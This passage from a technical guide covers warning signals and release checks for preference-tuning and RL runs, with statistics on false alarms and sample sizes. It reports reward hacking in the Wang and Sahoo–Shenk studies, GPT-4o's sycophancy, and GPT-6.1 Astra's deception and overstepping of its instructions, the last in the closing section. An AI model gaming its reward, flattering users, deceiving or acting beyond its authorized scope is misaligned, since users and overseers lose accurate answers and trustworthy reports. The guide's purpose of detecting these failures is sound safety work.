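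*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) contains the strongest test. Wang trained Qwen3 agents with GRPO on simulated household tasks and gave them a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly, while their success at the tasks fell to zero. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, so when every attempt fails, tiny differences in the bonus become the main training signal. Cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't prevent the collapse.

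Wang based an alarm on this explanation and tested it on three collapses that weren't used to develop it. It caught all three and raised one apparent false alarm in 11 healthy runs. That alarm may have been right, because a later evaluation placed the run below its baseline. With so few runs, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 36%.

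### When most alarms are false

An alarm can catch nearly every bad run even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose 10% of a team's runs degenerate, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also fires on 20% of healthy runs. In 100 runs, it fires on 9 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 27 warnings, or one in three, are correct.

The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only one of the 73 runs without an alarm is bad, which lowers the risk from 10% to about 1.4%. An alarm like this is a good reason to test a checkpoint, but not to abandon a run automatically.

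The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often runs fail. Li and colleagues trained 17 base models, of which 14 collapsed, and at that failure rate the same alarm would be correct about 95% of the time. If only 1% of a team's runs degenerated, it would be correct about 4% of the time. Developers therefore need the detection and false-alarm rates separately, because the share of correct alarms in a study is a poor guide to the share in their own runs.

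The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per run. If a program takes 40 readings during a run and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 33% of healthy runs will have at least one. Successive readings are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but the only way to find out by how much is to count how many complete healthy runs trigger an alarm.

### Thresholds chosen after the fact

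A researcher who looks back over failed runs can almost always find some signal that moved before the collapse. Suppose a useless signal has an even chance of doing so in any one run. The chance that it does so in all four of four failed runs is 1 in 16. If the researcher has logged 20 independent signals like this, the chance that at least one moved before all four collapses is 72%. Trying several thresholds for each signal raises that chance further.

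*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) proposes a collapse index based on changes in the shape of a model's internal representations. It reports average leads of about four to five epochs (passes over the data) for two small models that rate how similar two sentences are. Kalinowski tried 30 combinations of two settings at each of four layers, then took the lead at which the index correlated best with later performance. Several of the best results have a lead of exactly six epochs, which may be the longest lead included in the search.

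For a third model, BERT, the correlations had the wrong sign on average. The best lagged correlation was stronger than the unlagged one in only 52% of settings. Random noise should produce a figure above 50%, since the best of several lags is compared with a single unlagged correlation. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so a developer can't tell how often the index would interrupt a healthy run.

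Setting the threshold on one set of runs and testing it on another removes most of this advantage. Wang also posted cryptographic fingerprints of some predictions in a public file before the runs finished, so readers could check that nobody had altered the predictions.

### A diagnostic that length drove up

A monitor can also fail because it measures the same thing that the training objective rewards. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% as the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%.

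The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Because the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, the responses grew until many were cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk therefore can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They used one model and one random seed.

The Confidence Theater Score was designed to expose responses that look expert without being correct. It combined the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. In the first 45 steps it rose as accuracy fell, but the reward was rising too, so the developer learned nothing new from it. After training, nearly every response had the same high score, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

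Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. Counting the responses that contained a yes or a no would have exposed the failure. In preference tuning, held-out pairwise accuracy is not independent enough because, like the loss, it covers only the answers in the pairs. A win rate from a judge that favors long answers has the same problem if a similar judge labeled the training data.

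### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test of warning signals in preference tuning would start with a few dozen calibration runs that use ordinary models, datasets and settings. The researchers would define the onset of each failure before looking at any signal. The onset of lost arithmetic, for example, could be the first of two consecutive checkpoints that score at least five points below the SFT model. They would then choose a threshold for each signal that allows alarms in at most 5% of healthy runs, and publish the thresholds.

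Next they would do several hundred new training runs, chosen to resemble what developers do, and let every run finish even if an alarm fired, because stopping it early would hide whether it would have degenerated. If 10% of runs fail, 300 runs would give about 30 failures, enough to estimate a 90% detection rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. The other 270 runs would be enough to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate with a standard error of just over one percentage point. Using small models with LoRA adapters would reduce the compute needed, though the results would need confirming on larger models.

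Each signal would have to beat random alarms with the same false-alarm rate. It should also beat an alarm that always fires at the same step, chosen using the calibration runs. If most runs degenerate late in training, this fixed-step alarm could score well without measuring anything about the model, much like the token-limit rule in the single-answer study.

A second stage would test whether acting on the alarms helps. The researchers would randomly assign new runs to two groups. In the first, they would stop a run when an alarm fires and return to an earlier checkpoint. In the second, they would let the run continue to the end and then choose the best checkpoint by ordinary evaluation. If the two groups produced equally good models, the alarm's only benefit would be the computation it saved.

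## Which automated checks should run before deployment?

A pipeline should check the preference data before training, score fixed text every 50 to 100 steps, sample the model's own answers at each checkpoint, and compare the finished model with its starting model before release. Scores on fixed text are weak grounds for stopping a run and are better used to decide when to look at samples early.

No team has tested this whole pipeline, and few of its alarm thresholds have much behind them. The tables below label each threshold by origin:

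- "Formula" means it follows from the loss or from simple probability.
- "Study" means researchers used it or found it in an experiment.
- "Practice" means an engineer recommends it from experience.
- "Own runs" means a developer has to calibrate it on their own good and bad runs.

The last column rates the evidence that the check detects or predicts the failure at all.

### Before the run

| Check | Target failure | Cost | Alarm rule | Threshold | Evidence |
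|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label order | swapped answers | reading 50 pairs per source | reader disagrees with half the labels or more | formula | strong |
| Loss at the first step | wrong reference model or text format | one step | DPO loss clearly different from 0.693 | formula | strong |
| Cut answers | a model that doesn't stop | counting tokens | more than a few percent of answers lose their ending | own runs | untested |
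| Length gap | verbosity | counting tokens | chosen answers longer on average | own runs | moderate |
| Pair similarity | fewer refusals | one forward pass, or a refusal classifier | both answers refuse or both comply; high CHES score | study | moderate |
| Behavior forecast | sycophancy or another suspected trait | sampling the models that wrote the pairs | the chosen answers' model shows the trait more often | own runs | moderate |

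If a dataset combines several sources, each source needs its own label check, because a faulty script may have swapped the labels in only some of them. Fifty pairs from each source are enough to catch a complete swap. If the labels are correct and a reader normally agrees with 75% of correct labels, the chance that the reader agrees with 25 or fewer out of 50 is well under one in a thousand.

The check for cut answers is a precaution. Training programs cut text that exceeds a length limit, and an answer cut this way loses its end-of-text token, so the model can't learn from it where to stop. Nobody has measured how much damage this does, but counting the cut answers takes a minute.

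No length gap is known to be safe, so a developer who finds one should measure output length from the first checkpoint.

### Every 50 to 100 steps

These checks use teacher forcing on a few hundred held-out pairs and some test questions with reference answers. The texts must stay the same throughout the run.

| Check | Target failure | Extra work | Alarm rule | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
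| Pairwise accuracy | swapped labels | none | below 0.5 | formula | strong |
| Chosen reward on tool calls | lost skills | none | below zero | study | weak |
| Log-probability of correct test answers | lost skills | one more test set | large fall per token | own runs | moderate |
| Entropy and top-10 mass | narrowing or flattening | short script | entropy keeps falling from its peak, or mass drops | own runs | moderate |
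| Mass on the starting model's top ten tokens | collapse, incoherent text | short script | large fall | own runs | moderate |
| End-of-text probability | rambling, loops | short script | large fall | own runs | weak |
| Largest boost from the common-mode offset | collapse onto one token | longer script | a limit between 4.3 and 18 nats | study, in hindsight | moderate |

The last check is mainly for losses that average over tokens and for very short answers, where this kind of collapse is a real risk.

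TRL can already run much of this. According to Hugging Face, the DPO trainer accepts a dictionary of named evaluation sets, so a developer can get separate curves for chat, mathematics and tool calls. It also accepts a custom function for extra metrics, but not with the Liger kernel, a memory-saving add-on.

Scoring held-out pairs during training adds little computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so if the reference model's log-probabilities are already stored, training on one pair takes about as much as scoring three. With batches of 32, 100 training steps take about as much computation as scoring 9,600 pairs. Scoring 500 held-out pairs once every 100 steps therefore adds about 5%, or 1.3% with batches of 128.

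Short runs need more frequent readings, and ten per run is a sensible minimum.

### At each checkpoint

Here the model answers a few hundred fixed prompts, always with the same sampling settings and token limit.

| Check | Target failure | Cost | Alarm rule | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | padding, or answers that are too short | generation | 30% change from the starting model | practice | strong |
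| Truncation rate | loops | none after generation | over 20% of answers reach the limit | practice | moderate |
| Repetition | loops | none after generation | more answers with an eight-token repetition rate of 10% or higher | study for the 10%, own runs for the share | strong |
| Fluency under the starting model | incoherent text | one forward pass | average negative log-probability unusually high or low | own runs | moderate |
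| KL divergence | over-optimization | two forward passes | above the value at the pilot run's best win rate | own runs | moderate |

The two limits from practice come from *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a blog series by an engineer who is writing a book on post-training. He gives no data to support them. The answers from T-Tech's DPO model grew by 49% on a public test and 25% on an internal one, so the length alarm would have gone off only on the public test.

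The sample code in the series is less strict than the text. It prints a warning only when the mean length falls below half the baseline or rises above twice the baseline, so it would have missed both increases. It also takes length and KL divergence from the training log, but neither is among the 16 metrics that Hugging Face lists for the DPO trainer. On a DPO run these two alarms would never go off, and a developer could take the lack of warnings as a sign that the run is healthy. Any alarm is worth testing on a checkpoint that is known to be bad.

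If a developer supplies the KL divergence, the code warns above 0.5 by default. But in the Ultra-DPO experiments, the DPO model that beat its SFT model in 85% of comparisons had a KL divergence of 16.9 nats from it. The series also describes growing margins and an accuracy close to 1.0 as expected in DPO, though damaged models can show these too.

The first part of the series sensibly recommends reading samples from fixed prompts during training, but von Csefalvay's code samples only three prompts every 500 steps and stops each answer at 100 tokens. Three answers have an 86% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of answers, and they would not show a loop that starts after the cutoff.

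His suggestion to log two average lengths is more useful. One covers all answers, and the other covers only those that ended on their own. If 10% of answers run to a limit of 2,048 tokens and the rest average 300, the two figures are 475 and 300. The gap shows that a few answers reaching the limit caused the increase.

For agents, the equivalent of truncation is the share of tasks that reach the limit on rounds of tool use. Chen and colleagues trained question-answering agents with search tools and set the limit at 128 rounds. Before any fine-tuning, their model reached it on 45.5% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The model was repeating short messages, so its average token count looked efficient.

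### Before release

The candidate and its starting model should take the same tests under the same settings.

| Check | Target failure | Cost | Alarm rule | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, item by item | lost skills | benchmark runs | z above 2 in any skill, or a possible loss of over five points | formula; study for the five points | strong |
| Harmful requests, plain and with formatting instructions | weakened safeguards | many answers per request | compliance rises beyond chance | formula | strong |
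| Harmless requests that sound harmful | excessive refusals | a few hundred answers | refusals rise beyond chance | formula | strong |
| Objections to correct answers | sycophancy | about 1,000 exchanges | the model gives in more often, beyond chance | formula | strong |
| Requests that need no tool | unnecessary tool calls | a few hundred answers | calls rise beyond chance | formula | moderate |
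| Blind comparison | general loss of quality | judge calls | win rate not clearly above 50% | formula | moderate |
| Expert reading | failures nobody has a test for | staff time | several testers report the same problem | own judgment | moderate |

The evidence is strong for most of these checks because they measure the failure directly, but they miss any form of it that their prompts don't cover.

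A blind comparison presents the answers to the judge in random order and hides which model produced each one. The judge also needs checking. Tsymboi and colleagues at T-Tech compared their model judge with expert annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 with a single judging method for all tasks. It rose to 0.85 when they graded classification and information extraction against reference answers and gave the judge a checklist for open-ended tasks.

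They also test skills outside the one they are training. Their reinforcement learning for tool calls raised the Russian tool-call score from 58.2 to 66.7, but the score on their internal chat test fell from 66.0 to 62.7. The test for unnecessary calls comes from the same project. The reward counted only exact matches, and the model learned to call a tool when it was unclear whether one was needed.

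Printing length beside every score also helped them. When they adapted the reward model to in-house preferences, the trained model's average answer grew from 286 to 362 tokens while its score on the internal test fell from 70.7 to 68.6. They went back to the general reward model.

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 releases include the checkpoints from before and after DPO, so outsiders could measure the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy. A team that keeps the checkpoint from every stage can run new tests on old models when someone reports a problem.

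### How many samples are enough?

To see a failure at least once with 95% probability, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

answers, where p is the share of answers that fail. That is 59 answers for a failure rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The formula assumes independent answers, so a hundred answers to each of three prompts are a poor substitute for one answer to each of 300.

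Detecting an increase in the failure rate takes more answers. A developer needs about 300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 5%, and about 2,300 from each to have the same chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%.

For accuracy, the smallest difference between two independent scores that stands out from chance is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 items, two independent scores must differ by 4.0 percentage points for the difference to stand out from sampling noise. Comparing answers to the same items before and after training is more sensitive, and a difference of 2 points is enough if a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong. In a blind comparison without ties, a win rate of 55% is distinguishable from 50% with about 400 prompts, but with 100 prompts the win rate must reach 60%.

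Many published tests are too small to reliably detect the changes reported from them. Chen and colleagues ran DPO six times from one SFT model, each time with a different way of shortening the chosen examples. One run diverged and has no scores. On a search test with 171 questions, accuracy fell in all five of the others, by 4 to 11 points. With that many questions, two independent scores must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the largest fall is convincing on its own. The five falls together are weaker evidence than they seem because all are measured against one baseline score of 64.3%, which may have been high by chance. Running the SFT model on the test again would help show whether it was.

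Comparing results question by question would also reveal a problem. In one of the runs, the number of correct answers fell from 110 to 93. By the test for gains and losses in the section on lost skills, that drop is significant if no more than about 70 questions in total switched between correct and incorrect. The average over all four of the team's tests fell by only 1.2 points in this run, so it gave little sign of a problem.

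Near-duplicate items also make a test weaker than it looks. T-Tech's internal requests often come from templates in which only a name or number changes, so the team groups similar prompts before sampling from about 100,000 monthly requests. If a test has 1,000 items built from 200 templates, and the model gets all five versions of each template right or wrong together, the threshold rises from 4 points to 9.

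A developer who sets alarm thresholds from their own past runs needs enough healthy runs to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading is more extreme than any from 19 healthy runs. If the next healthy run is similar, its reading is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With only four earlier runs, the chance is 20%. The developer also needs bad runs to test whether the alarm catches them, and can produce some with a very low β, a high learning rate or three times the normal number of steps. Hugging Face's manual describes an add-on, RapidFire AI, that trains several DPO configurations at once, even on a single GPU.

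### What to do when an alarm goes off

The developer first saves the checkpoint and lets the run continue while someone investigates, since the alarm may be false. The developer then generates answers to fresh prompts, repeats the measurement, and reads a few dozen answers next to the starting model's. If the problem is real, the run should go back to the last checkpoint that passed the sampling tests.

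Unless the developer specifies a reference model, TRL's trainer uses the model as it was when the run began. Starting a new run from the saved checkpoint therefore makes that checkpoint the reference and hides the earlier drift, just as a reset between rounds does. Passing the original SFT model as the reference avoids this.

If the earlier checkpoint isn't good enough to release, the next run needs a change. The table suggests where to start.

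| Problem in the samples or tests | First change to try |
|---|---|
| Large KL divergence and worse answers | fewer steps, a lower learning rate or a higher β |
| Longer answers that are no better | a length term in the loss |
| One token or word dominates | a loss that sums over tokens, if the current one averages |
| Errors in mathematics or tool calls | a likelihood term for the chosen answer |
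| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | removing pairs whose answers both refuse or both comply |
| More sycophancy | a lower learning rate, or pairs written by other models |
| Many wrong labels | correcting them, or a loss that allows for them |

The changes to β and the learning rate match von Csefalvay's advice for runaway KL divergence, but they usually also weaken the intended effect. For the last row, TRL has a "robust" setting that takes the estimated share of swapped labels (up to 50%) as an input.

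Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret, but a single good rerun is still weak evidence because runs with identical settings can end very differently, as Yuan's did.

### The GPT-4o update of 2025

OpenAI had most of the release checks above when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

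OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning, not offline DPO. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and several reward signals are used to rate them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

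OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update "generally looked good", including those of behavior. In an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

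The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The A/B test was also less independent than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that learns to please users will do well in both training and the A/B test.

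OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users to give early feedback. More user feedback would not have been enough in this case, because the users in the A/B test liked the model.

Testers' impressions are hard to turn into a release rule because someone will dislike almost any new model. One workable rule is to delay the release when several testers report the same problem, until someone has written a test for it and the model has passed.

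### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, behavioral tests did stop a release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, until researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

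The comparison with an earlier model was important here. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for staying within its authorized scope and one for reporting its actions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model was delayed rather than cancelled and that it had become more persistent at completing tasks. Persistence probably helps on capability tests, so those tests alone could have made the model look like an improvement.

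OpenAI had made a similar comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size can detect changes in rare behavior. If one model had averaged one flag per 1,000 tasks and the other half as many, the counts would be about 54 and 27, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

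Few teams can run 54,000 tasks, but a small team can copy the order of the tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment testing at internal deployment, before the model reaches outside users. A team that tunes its own model could likewise give the candidate to its staff first and rerun the release tests with prompts from their work.
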